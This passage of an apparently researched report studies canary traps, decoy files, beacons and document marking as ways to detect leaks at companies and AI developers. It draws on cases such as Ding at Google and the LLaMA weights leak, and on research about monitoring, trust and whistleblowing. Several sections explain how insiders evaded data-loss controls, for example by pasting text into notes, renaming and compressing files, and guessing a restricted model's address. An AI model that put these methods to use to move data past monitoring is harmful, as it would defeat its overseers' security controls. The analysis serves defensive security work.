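| Case | Was there already a suspect? | Time to detection | What the evidence pointed to | Did the trap prevent the loss? |
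|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rippling | Yes, from search logs | Hours after the letter, about four months after the searches began | One employee, and someone connected with the letter's recipients | No, but it helped to end the alleged leaks |
| Mistral | Unknown | About three days after the upload | A customer's employee, by unknown means | No |
| Tesla, first trap | Unknown | Unknown | One recipient, by Musk's account | No |
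| Tesla, later trap | Unknown | No detection reported | Nobody | No |
| Rooney | Yes | Within five months of planting the first false story | One account, and later two people through their messages | Only by replacing true stories with false ones |

Prior suspicion makes a large difference to what a trap can prove. With the invented rates from the earlier example (0.6 for a leaker and 0.005 for an innocent person), touching a decoy multiplies the odds that someone is a leaker by 0.6 / 0.005 = 120. The result depends on how likely the person was to be a leaker before the touch:

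| Chance that the person is a leaker before the alert | Chance after the alert |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3,000 (any employee) | 4% |
| 1 in 10 (some grounds for suspicion) | 93% |
| 1 in 2 (strong grounds for suspicion) | 99% |

Rippling and Rooney were closer to the lower rows of this table, so their success is weak evidence that scattering decoys among thousands of employees and waiting for an alert would work. It is better evidence for traps that a security team designs after other evidence has produced a short list of suspects. The rates would also differ for such traps, because bait that fits a particular suspect should tempt a guilty person more often.

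Suspicion can mislead the people who set a trap. Rooney showed her false stories only to Vardy's account, so she could confirm her suspicion of that account but couldn't have discovered a different leaker. If the stories had never appeared, she would have had to start again with someone else. A company with five suspects can avoid this by giving each a different false detail at the same time. It should decide beforehand what result would clear a suspect, because if none of the details leak, the leaker may only have become careful.

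None of the traps kept the original secrets from getting out. Rippling set its trap after months of alleged leaks, and Rooney set hers because *The Sun* had already published her private posts. The traps helped by preventing further leaks. That is more useful for a sales pipeline, where the information changes every week, than for model weights, because a thief can take the weights in a single copy and catching the thief afterwards doesn't bring them back.

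Once exposed, people also had a chance to destroy evidence. O'Brien reset and then smashed a phone, and Watt's phone ended up in the sea. Rippling's case was less vulnerable because the crucial search was recorded in the company's own logs. An AI developer should copy the logs and secure company devices before a suspect learns of the trap.

### Why failed traps are hard to find

Successful traps are much more likely to become public than failed ones. A company that catches a spy can sue, and a celebrity who catches a false friend has a story that newspapers want. A company that plants false documents and never sees them leak has no reason to announce it, and may not know whether the trap failed or there was no leaker.

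Suppose companies set 100 traps and 10 of them catch a leaker. If five of the successes and one of the failures become public, anyone who counted only the public cases would conclude that traps work 83 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

Many successful traps stay secret. An employer may prefer to let a leaker resign quietly, both to avoid embarrassment and to reuse the trap. Intelligence services have even stronger reasons not to reveal their methods. The public cases therefore show that traps sometimes succeed, but not how often.

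Wrongful accusations are probably the hardest outcomes to find. An employee who loses a job over a marked document may never learn about the mark, or may sign a settlement that forbids discussing it. Tesla's later trap could have led to a wrongful accusation against the executive if somebody had leaked his version and Musk hadn't known that everyone had it.

The public cases also over-represent careless leakers, because a spy who avoided every bait would not appear in them. In the online discussion of the Rippling complaint, one commenter said that people who resort to corporate espionage lack sound judgement, and another corrected this to people "who are caught". Thousands of searches on a monitored system are much easier to notice than a researcher leaking a few files from their own project.

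The reliability of these accounts also depends on who gave them. Rippling, Musk and Mensch each described a leak from their own company, and all three had reasons to make the company look capable of finding leakers. Rooney's account also came from her at first, but she then had to defend it at trial against an opponent with strong reasons to look for faults in it. Her trap therefore has the strongest evidence behind it, even though the information involved least resembles an AI company's secrets.

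An AI developer could avoid the selection problem in its own records by registering every trap before planting it. Each entry would describe the bait, who could see it, and what would count as a success. An auditor could later count how many traps caught someone, how many nobody touched, and how many pointed to an innocent person, without publishing where any current trap is.

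## Espionage and theft cases, and whether a canary would have helped

No canary is known to have played a part in the best-documented theft of AI secrets. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files over almost a year, and Google discovered the copying 19 months after it began. A decoy that raised an alert when opened would probably have missed him, because his job gave him permission to read the files he took. A planted phrase that raised an alert when it left the network would have been more likely to catch him.

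Court records and company statements establish what people took and how others found out. Any claim about what a canary would have done in each case is an inference from those facts.

### How Ding copied the files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he was authorised to read confidential documents about the chips, machines and software in those data centres. These included the most sensitive documents, which Google restricted to employees whose duties related to them.

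Prosecutors described a simple method:

1. He copied the contents of a document into Apple Notes, a note-taking program on his company laptop.
2. He converted the note into a PDF.
3. He uploaded the PDF to a personal Google Cloud account.

They said the method helped him evade immediate detection but did not explain why. One likely reason is that some monitoring software identifies a confidential file by its name, label or checksum (a short number computed from the file's contents). A new PDF made from a note shares none of these with the original.

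Ding uploaded files from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), prosecutors counted more than 500 files in the account, and a year later more than 1,000. The documents described Google's own AI chips, the systems it builds around other companies' chips, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges didn't involve model weights.

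Less than a month after the first upload, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told neither Google nor his manager about either business.

### What the monitoring missed

Google had extensive monitoring. It logged employees' uploads to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and its data-loss prevention system monitored certain transfers. Another system compared where an employee's badge opened a door with where that employee logged in. Google also limited network access for staff travelling in China.

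On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google noticed this upload, and an investigator had spoken to him by 8 December. Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave Google. He signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, and did not mention the earlier uploads.

Ding resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing in November. The indictment doesn't identify who told the company. Google suspended his access, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Investigators also watched footage from the entrance to his building, which showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this.

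Google therefore already had a record of the theft, but nobody had looked at it. If investigators had searched the same history on 8 December, they would presumably have found the 1,000 files three weeks earlier. The delay mattered because Ding downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. He also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and the FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

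A company could close this gap without planting canaries if it routinely searched a person's full history after a single suspicious upload. OpenAI reportedly uses a search tool to investigate news leaks, which suggests that software could do much of the reading.

### The conviction and the sentence

On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The jury deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Ding's lawyers did not deny that he had copied the documents. They argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that prosecutors were treating violations of Google's employee rules as crimes, as Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026)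 reported on the first day of the trial.

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts in August because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft counts stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

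Both sides are appealing. The Justice Department wants the espionage convictions reinstated, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is contesting the theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The ABC News article also reports that the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, three related firms and the start-up programme that funded Zhisuan in October.

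In the August ruling, the court described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still went undiscovered for 19 months, so a careful thief with the same access could presumably have avoided detection for at least as long.

### What canaries might have done about Ding

Ding opened so many of his own project's documents that an access decoy among them would probably have produced an alert eventually, but it would have produced alerts about his teammates too. A decoy further from his daily work might have been more informative. His job was to make one family of chips run efficiently, and some of what he took concerned the design of another family. If few people on his team ever read chip designs, a decoy placed among those designs would have caused fewer false alarms.

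A beacon would almost certainly have failed, because its hidden link or image usually doesn't survive when someone copies a document's text into a note. The PDF would have contained only what was in the note.

Copy-specific marks would have added nothing in Ding's case. Google's first lead was his company, not a leaked document, and the FBI found the files in his own account.

The most promising canary is a unique phrase, such as an invented codename for a component, planted in a small share of real documents. Text remains intact when it is copied into Apple Notes and converted to a PDF. If the data-loss software could read text in PDFs and searched uploads to personal accounts for such phrases, it would have had many chances to find one. The table assumes that one document in 100 contained a phrase and that Ding chose documents regardless of whether they contained one.

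| Files uploaded | Chance that at least one contains a planted phrase |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% |

At an even pace, Ding would have taken 100 files after about five weeks. Even if only one document in 500 contained a planted phrase, the chance of at least one appearing among 1,000 files would be 86 per cent.

Data-loss software can also compare uploads with the text of real confidential documents, without a planted phrase. This covers every document, but ordinary technical language causes accidental matches that somebody has to sort through. A match on an invented codename needs much less interpretation. Neither method would have worked if Ding had photographed his screen with a phone or encrypted the PDFs before uploading them.

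### Why permission to read defeats most access decoys

Honest people have a reason to avoid a decoy on a forbidden server, but no reason to avoid one stored among the files they need for their work.

Suppose one document in 1,000 is a decoy. An honest engineer who opens 500 documents in a year has a 39 per cent chance of touching one:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

A thief who opens 1,500 documents, some for work and the rest to steal, has a 78 per cent chance of opening at least one decoy. An alert therefore only doubles the odds that someone is a thief. In the earlier example, where innocent people rarely touched decoys, it multiplied those odds by 120. Adding more decoys makes an alert even less informative. If one document in 100 is a decoy, the thief and the innocent employee each have a more than 99 per cent chance of opening one, and an alert provides practically no information.

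Anything the company does to help honest engineers avoid the fake documents would also help a thief who works with them. This applies whether it tells the team which documents are fake or gives the fakes names that a colleague would recognise as wrong. Ben Salem's students could name decoys so that only a stranger would open them because the thief in those experiments was a stranger.

Two differences remain between the honest engineer and the thief: how many files they open and what they do with them afterwards. Ding's 1,000 files might have stood out against his past behaviour, although spread over almost a year they come to about three a day. Honest engineers rarely send confidential documents to a personal account, so checking uploads for a planted phrase can help identify a thief.

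Access decoys can still catch authorised people who stray outside their own area. Decoys are more useful if a company grants permissions for each project and withdraws them when it ends, because more of a thief's reading then differs from what colleagues do.

### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers, and helped develop and train its language model, Grok. On 28 August 2025, xAI sued him for breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful access to data, and fraud (xAI, *Complaint*, 2025).

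According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, xAI let Li sell millions of dollars' worth of shares in two parts. The company alleges that he copied trade secrets to his own devices on 25 July, the day he received the money from the second sale, and resigned three days later. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*, citing the complaint, reports that xAI discovered the copying through routine security reviews after he left. xAI says that Li admitted it in a handwritten document at meetings on 14 and 15 August, with his criminal defence lawyer present. The company had therefore found out within three weeks of the alleged copying.

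These are one side's allegations. They describe xAI promptly running a routine check on a departing employee's activity, a step Google took late. The check couldn't prevent the loss because it came after he had left. Even a check on the day he resigned would have come three days after the loss.

An access decoy would probably not have helped. Engineers who work on a program normally keep a copy of its whole source code on their computers, and making that copy reads every file, including any decoys. The decoy would therefore have set off an alert for each of Li's colleagues too.

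A planted phrase would have been harder to detect in Li's case than in Ding's. xAI alleges that Li renamed files, compressed them before the transfer, and deleted his browser history and system logs. Renaming defeats a filter that looks for file names. Compression hides a phrase from software that doesn't unpack files before searching them, though much data-loss-prevention software unpacks common formats. xAI could have guarded against the deletions by keeping its logs on a server where employees couldn't alter them. Its reviews found the copying anyway, so it must have had some record that Li hadn't removed.

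In a later lawsuit against OpenAI, which had hired Li, xAI alleged that he had uploaded all of Grok's source code to personal iCloud and GitHub accounts and then opened those accounts from OpenAI's network (summarised in the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*). If the claims are true, a document with a working beacon might have recorded an internet address belonging to OpenAI. Source code is a poor place for a beacon because reading code doesn't run it, but codebases often include manuals and design documents that could contain one. A fake password in a configuration file might also have raised an alert if anybody had tried it.

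A beacon signal showing that somebody on OpenAI's network had opened a file would have been less useful in court than it sounds, because it couldn't have shown that anyone at OpenAI had asked for the file, or that the person who opened it was anyone other than Li. Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI on 15 June 2026, holding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take the secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The ruling didn't decide xAI's separate claims against Li.

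To prove that a competitor used its stolen code, a company would do better to plant a pointless routine in the code, much as map-makers added invented towns to catch copiers. The routine can be the same for every employee, because in a case like Li's the company already knows whom it suspects. But the company would have to get a court to order the competitor to show its code, and an engineer who rewrote the program from memory would leave the routine out.

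In the same lawsuit, xAI alleged that a second engineer, Fraiture, had copied code by AirDrop, Apple's short-range wireless transfer between devices. Because such a transfer needn't cross the company's network, detecting planted phrases in it would require software on the laptop rather than a network filter.

### The weights that Meta gave to researchers

Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. It published the research but gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download them. The four models had about 118 billion weights in total. At two bytes each, they took up roughly 236 gigabytes, small enough to store on a home computer.

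No investigation was needed to discover the leak, because the leaker announced it. Meta asked websites to remove copies but defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It has not publicly named the leaker.

A decoy would have been useless, since Meta had invited the recipients to download the files. A beacon was technically possible, because LLaMA's files used the pickle format, in which NVIDIA later demonstrated one. It would have gone off as people loaded the model. That would have shown how far the model had spread, but it would have identified the source of the leak only if the beacon in each recipient's copy contacted a different address. Approved researchers would also have set it off every day, and one of them would probably have noticed the model contacting Meta.

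Copy-specific marks fit this case better than any other here, because the complete leaked files became public and a list of approved recipients existed. But the recipients apparently all had identical files. The developers of llama.cpp, a program for running the models on ordinary computers, published a single list of checksums for users to verify their downloads. Changing even one weight changes a file's checksum, so one list could work for everyone only if the copies were identical.

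Meta could have marked each recipient's copy of the weights with little effort by altering the last digit of a few thousand weights in a different pattern. The mark would probably have survived, because the leaker posted the files as they were, though a more careful leaker might have removed it. It would have identified an approved application, but the name on that application might have been false, and thousands of people would already have had the weights. The mark's main value would have been to deter leaks, and it could have done that only if Meta had told recipients that their copies were marked.

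### The address that outsiders guessed

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. By that account, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had access to its systems, and the group guessed the model's online address from the pattern of earlier addresses. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence of effects on its own systems.

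The public record consists of a news report and a company statement. The access became public after about two weeks, when someone described it to a reporter. Nothing in the news report suggests that the group obtained the weights. But they could ask the model questions, which is already a serious failure for a model restricted because of its capabilities.

This is the one case at an AI developer in which an access decoy looks like a good fit. Organisations with permission receive the correct address and have no reason to try others, while people who are guessing do. Anthropic could have set up fake models at several plausible addresses. If outsiders try d decoys and one real address in random order, they reach the real one first with probability 1/(d + 1), so the chance of an alert before they succeed is

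d / (d + 1).

Three decoys give a 75 per cent chance of detection, and nine give 90 per cent. But the group knew the address pattern and may have guessed right the first time, in which case decoys at other addresses would not have detected it. Security scanners that test lists of addresses would also cause some false alarms. Checking on every request whether the account had permission to use that model would have been simpler.

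There was no file in which to plant a beacon. Anthropic could have marked only the model's answers, by varying their wording for each account, and the marks would have helped only if the group had published those answers. Giving each vendor employee a separate login would identify an account more directly.

### The innocent man the FBI pursued

In all four of these cases, investigators either had the right suspect or had no named suspect. In the hunt for Robert Hanssen, they suspected the wrong man. Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow in three periods between 1979 and 2001. After Aldrich Ames, a spy inside the CIA, was arrested in 1994, the FBI realised that he couldn't account for everything the Russians had learned. By the late 1990s its investigators had settled on Brian Kelley, a CIA officer who had worked on one of the betrayed cases and jogged in a park where the unknown spy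 had left packages.

The FBI tested Kelley by sending a man with a foreign accent to his door. The man told him that the authorities knew about his spying and gave him escape instructions. The FBI expected a guilty officer to follow the instructions or contact the Russians.

Kelley reported the visit to the CIA the next day, as an honest officer should, but the investigators thought that only a master spy could have stayed so calm and seen through the trap. He also passed a lie-detector test, and they concluded that he was good at beating the machine.

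A little arithmetic shows the mistake. Suppose that 95 per cent of innocent officers would report such a visitor and that half of all spies would too, to look innocent. Someone who began with a 50 per cent chance of being the spy then has a chance of

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 34 per cent

after reporting it. The figures are invented, but for a report to raise suspicion, spies would have to report strange visitors more often than innocent people do. If the investigators would also have taken silence as a sign of guilt, no response could have cleared Kelley, and the test was worthless before the man knocked.

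FBI agents confronted Kelley in August 1999 and questioned members of his family. The CIA put him on leave for about 18 months. In autumn 1999, Hanssen resumed contact with the Russians after an eight-year break. The FBI identified Hanssen only when it bought a file from a former Russian intelligence officer. The file included a bag with the spy's fingerprints and a recording of his voice, which investigators had expected to be Kelley's.

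A 2003 review by the Justice Department's inspector general found that the squad was so committed to its belief in Kelley's guilt that it lost some of its objectivity and gave too little thought to other explanations. Senior managers pressed for a result but didn't question the premise. Before the Russian file arrived, the FBI hadn't opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees, although the spy had betrayed a great deal of FBI information.

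A trap for Kelley could never have exposed Hanssen, but a decoy elsewhere might have. Hanssen searched the FBI's computerised case files for his own name and address and for terms connected with his methods, to find out whether anyone suspected him. The FBI rarely checked who was searching for what. A fake file about a suspected spy inside the Bureau would have had a fair chance of attracting him, and few of his colleagues had a reason to look for one. But someone at the FBI would have had to suspect that the spy worked there before planting the file.

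AI developers could use the same idea, since a leaker may well search internal records for signs of an investigation. A fake leak inquiry in the security team's files would also attract employees who were only curious, and the company would have to keep the real inquiry somewhere else.

Kelley eventually got his job and reputation back, but many of the people James Angleton suspected did not. Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, spent much of the 1960s searching for a Soviet spy he believed existed largely because of claims by one defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn. The hunt affected about 40 officers and found no spy. Peter Karlow lost his career in 1963, partly because Golitsyn thought the traitor's name began with K. A 1980 law let the CIA compensate officers it had wronged, and Karlow received his money more than two decades after he was forced out.

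### The cases against the three mechanisms

The last three columns are inferences.

| Case | How it came to light | Access decoy | Beacon | Copy-specific mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | News of his company, 19 months after the first upload | Unlikely, though a planted phrase checked on upload probably would have worked | No | No |
| Li, xAI (alleged) | Review after he left, within three weeks | Unlikely | Possibly, if he opened a marked document at his new job | Only if the code reappeared |
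| LLaMA, Meta | Public post, about a week after release | No | Spread only, not the source | Probably, but after the loss |
| Mythos Preview, Anthropic | Press report, after about two weeks | Probably, at addresses that outsiders might guess | No | Unlikely |
| Hanssen, FBI | Purchased Russian file, 21 years after he began | Possibly, as a fake investigation file | No | Only after the FBI had the Russian file |

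## How traps and monitoring affect trust and whistleblowing

Nobody appears to have published a study of how planted canaries affect employees' trust in their employer. The closest evidence concerns electronic monitoring at work and the fake phishing emails that companies send their own staff, so it applies to canaries only by analogy. Employees tend to react better when an employer is open about monitoring, and worse when it punishes them for mistakes. A company that uses a canary to find and dismiss a whistleblower may also be breaking the law, and its own records of the trap could help prove it.

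### What monitoring does to stress and performance

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples covering 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples. Some studies probably appear in both meta-analyses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. The table gives correlations with monitoring, where zero means no relationship.

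| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02, not significant | −0.10 |
| Overall performance | 0.05, not significant | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or wasting company resources | Not reported | 0.09 |

These effects are small. With a correlation of 0.19, a monitored employee picked at random would be more stressed than an unmonitored one about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if monitoring made no difference.

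How an employer monitors people seems to matter more than whether it monitors them at all. Ravid and colleagues found that when employers were more open about monitoring, workers tended to have better attitudes to work (0.24), a stronger sense of fairness (0.22) and higher job satisfaction (0.38). More invasive monitoring, which covers more activities, singles out individuals or gives them less control, was associated with worse attitudes (−0.17) and lower performance (−0.22).

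The stated purpose of monitoring may also matter. Attitudes were worse where employers monitored to appraise performance, prevent losses or protect profits (−0.20), and very slightly better where the purpose was safety or administration (0.05), though the second figure comes from only three samples. A canary could fit either group, since it prevents losses but also protects a technology that might be dangerous in the wrong hands. Employees' reactions may depend on which reason they believe.

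Most of this research concerns monitoring that records how people work, hour by hour. Siegel and colleagues note that even the studies in real workplaces focused on call centres, where the work is highly standardised. A canary records nothing about an employee until they touch it, so it may well cause less stress than software that counts keystrokes. But a canary depends on concealment, which is the feature most likely to damage employees' attitudes.

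### Whether monitoring causes rule-breaking

Chase Thiel, who studies business ethics at the University of Wyoming, has tested whether monitoring makes people behave worse. *Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires* (Jean, 2022) describes two of the studies. In a survey of 100 US employees, monitored employees reported taking more unapproved breaks, ignoring more instructions and stealing more equipment. The survey doesn't establish that monitoring caused this behavior, because employers may introduce monitoring where staff already break rules.

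In the second study, Thiel and colleagues gave 200 employees a series of tasks on which they could cheat, and told half of them that they would be monitored. That half cheated more. In BRINK News' *Are You Happy to Be Electronically Monitored by Your Company?*, Thiel attributes this to monitored people feeling less in control of their choices and so less responsible for them. The effect was weaker among employees who thought their company treated them fairly.

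The experiment is better evidence of cause than the survey, but cheating on a short task is very different from stealing a training recipe, for which an employee risks their career and possibly prison. The finding is more relevant to minor rule-breaking that makes leaks easier, such as sending work files to a private account or ignoring limits on who may read a document.

A field study that followed a software company in Portugal comes closer to an AI developer's workforce. The researchers concluded that monitoring employees' internet use and threatening to punish them had backfired, according to *Discipline Employees for Wasting Time Online?* (2024), from the University of Alabama's Culverhouse business school. This study, too, dealt with wasting time rather than leaks.

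### Support as a defence against insiders

Moore, Perl and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University argued in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016) that companies can reduce insider risk by treating employees well. They surveyed people who run insider-threat programmes, one from each organisation, about how often insiders misused computers there and how far employees felt that the organisation valued them, cared about their well-being and treated them fairly.

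Among the 23 organisations with usable answers, each extra point of perceived support on a five-point scale was associated with about one point less misbehaviour. The size of this relationship is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.41 to 2.71 points. Fair treatment by itself had a weaker relationship with misbehaviour, of about a third of a point.

The survey is weak evidence that support prevents leaks. Each respondent estimated both support and misbehaviour, so someone who thought well of their employer could have rated it favourably on both. Only about five of the 23 respondents answered every question, and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. They describe the study as exploratory and say its results can't be generalised to other organisations.

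*Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, a later article from the same research programme, still treats monitoring as necessary but warns that relying on control alone can turn staff against the organisation. It suggests combining controls with supportive measures, for example by pairing penalties for rule violations with a confidential grievance procedure.

Resentment of canaries could cancel out their benefit if it led more people to leak. Suppose, purely for illustration, that canaries detect 60 per cent of leakers, but the company acts in time to prevent the loss in only a quarter of those cases. Canaries would then prevent 15 per cent of losses, and an 18 per cent rise in the number of leakers would cancel out that benefit (1.18 × 0.85 ≈ 1). If the company acted in time in every case, the number of leakers would have to rise by 150 per cent. Trust therefore matters more for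 marks that identify a leaker after the loss than for alerts that can stop it.

### When employers deceive their own staff

Simulated phishing is the common practice closest to planting canaries, because in both the employer creates a false item and watches who falls for it. In simulated phishing, a company sends its employees imitations of the emails that criminals use to steal passwords, and records who clicks on the link.

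Phishing training has a small measured effect on behaviour. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation to different kinds of training or none. Across ten fake phishing emails sent over eight months, the training that people received after clicking lowered the average failure rate by only 2 per cent.

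The choice of bait made far more difference. Some emails fooled 1 or 2 per cent of recipients and others about 30 per cent, and more than half of the employees clicked on at least one during the study. Responses to decoy files could easily vary in the same way. If a file has a very tempting name, people may open it merely out of curiosity.

Evidence about how employees feel about being tested is more mixed. *Simulated Stress* (Schöps, Gutfleisch et al., 2024) surveyed 408 employees of a manufacturing company immediately after they had clicked on a simulated phishing email or reported it. Those who clicked felt more stressed and less confident about recognising phishing. Yet most people in both groups thought the simulation was a good idea, even though the company hadn't announced it.

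Only 5.4 per cent of the employees who clicked or reported took part, and the most annoyed may have closed the questionnaire. The two groups also weren't randomly assigned, so stress could have made some people click. The researchers measured stress and confidence, and treated harm to trust as a hypothesis others proposed. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study of 4,554 employees, similarly notes that security professionals see simulated phishing as a possible source of conflict with staff.

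People's reactions to a simulated phishing test seem to depend a good deal on what happens to those who fail. In an experiment summarised by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, participants who fell for a fake email either lost part of their pay, had to take a training course, or received a short message to read. All three measures made people less likely to fall for later emails. The fine and the compulsory course also increased anxiety and seemed less fair, while the short message avoided both problems. CREST notes that some common claims about simulated phishing and trust have never been tested directly.

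Employees probably find phishing exercises easier to forgive than canaries. In an exercise, the company tests everyone, reveals the deception within seconds, and usually responds with a web page of advice. A canary may stay hidden for years, and the employee may first hear of it in an interview about a suspected crime. The experiment with fines is therefore a better guide to how employees would react to canaries than the favourable opinions of people who were only shown advice.

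### The case for watching a few false items

The best argument for canaries is that they let a company monitor a few false items instead of everyone's conversations. OpenAI's reported leak-tracing tool searches employees' Slack messages and email, most of which have nothing to do with any leak, whereas a decoy file contains no one's private messages. In the earlier example of a company with 3,000 staff, 2,984 of the 2,999 innocent employees would not set off an alert in a year.

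Decoys also apply the same test to everyone, so an alert goes off in the same way for an executive and a junior engineer. An investigator who reads messages has to decide whose to read and which remarks sound disloyal, and may be harder on people who complain. Ravid and colleagues found that people dislike more invasive monitoring, which supports this argument, though none of the studies compared decoys with reading messages.

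The argument works only if the company gives up some of its other monitoring. A company that adds decoys to full monitoring of email and chat has increased its surveillance, even if only slightly. It could instead promise to search private messages only after a canary alert and a second piece of evidence, and let an auditor check that it keeps the promise.

Copy-specific marks are harder to defend in this way because they make every recipient's copy of a memo potential evidence against that person, whereas a decoy affects only the people who access it.

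### Secrecy, entrapment and guarded conversation

Secrecy is the most obvious objection. Research on openness favours telling employees how a company monitors them, but decoys work only if employees don't know which items are fake. Nobody has tested whether announcing the programme is enough to produce the better attitudes that Ravid and colleagues found, or whether employees care mainly about the part that stays secret.

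An ordinary canary isn't entrapment under US criminal law, though critics may also raise that objection. Entrapment is a defence for people whom government agents persuaded to commit a crime they weren't already inclined to commit. A decoy file in a folder doesn't persuade anyone, and the defence applies to criminal prosecutions, not to decisions by private employers.

What the bait tests still matters morally. A fake password that works only outside the company tests whether somebody will misuse a password, while a fake file called "Layoffs, confidential" tests whether people worry about their jobs. If the bait is an invented safety incident that management has supposedly concealed, the most conscientious employee may be the most likely to act on it. Bait aimed at one person is even more troubling, especially if someone urges them to take it, as the FBI's visitor did with Brian Kelley.

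The third objection is that researchers will become more guarded with one another. In *Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein studied a factory in China and found that workers who are being watched may hide what they are doing, including useful experiments. Giving groups of workers a little more privacy improved their production lines' performance. An AI laboratory is a very different workplace, but it also depends on people trying things that may look odd or fail.

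Marked documents could discourage sharing. If a researcher knows that their copy of a memo identifies them, they risk losing their job if they forward it to a colleague who leaks it. The safe choice is to forward nothing, which helps security but hurts research. With altered recipes, employees also can no longer assume that internal documents are accurate. If 3,000 employees each spent five extra minutes a week checking whether a detail was real, the company would lose 250 hours a week, or the work of about six people.

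Some of this harm comes with any effort to protect research ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more sharply for algorithmic insights than for model weights. Marking everyday memos could make that conflict much worse, but a few decoys on restricted servers would add little to it.

Guardedness among colleagues would be most harmful in safety work. A researcher who sees a worrying test result needs to ask others whether they have seen it too, but may hesitate if the result could be bait or if asking could later look like gathering evidence.

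### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in spring 2024, and the two sides disagree about why. A hacker had broken into the company's internal messaging systems the year before. Morris (2024) reports in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* that the breach led Aschenbrenner to send the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to the memo. Morris also cites a press report that the company fired him for allegedly leaking information to journalists.

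In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI gave him a formal warning for taking the memo to the board, and later told him that the memo was a major reason it was dismissing him instead of warning him again. He said the alleged leak was a document about future safety and security measures, which he had checked for sensitive material and then shared with three outside researchers for comment.

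A canary could have settled very little of this dispute. A copy-specific mark might have confirmed whose copy the outside researchers received, but Aschenbrenner openly says he sent them a document. The two sides disagree about whether it was confidential and whether the memo to the board influenced his dismissal. An outsider would need to see the company's rules on sharing drafts, how it treated others who shared them, and the messages between the managers who decided to dismiss him to answer those questions.

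The case also shows how a leak investigation can look like a pretext. Many researchers have probably shared a draft too widely at some point. If a company looks for such lapses only among people who have criticised it, it can be treating them unfairly even when its evidence of a leak is accurate. A canary programme that applies the same rules to everyone is less open to this suspicion, provided managers can't choose which alerts to pursue.

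### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and six of the 13 signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

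The letter asked companies to make four commitments:

1. They would not use contracts to stop people from criticising them over risks, or take away money that people had already earned because of such criticism.
2. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
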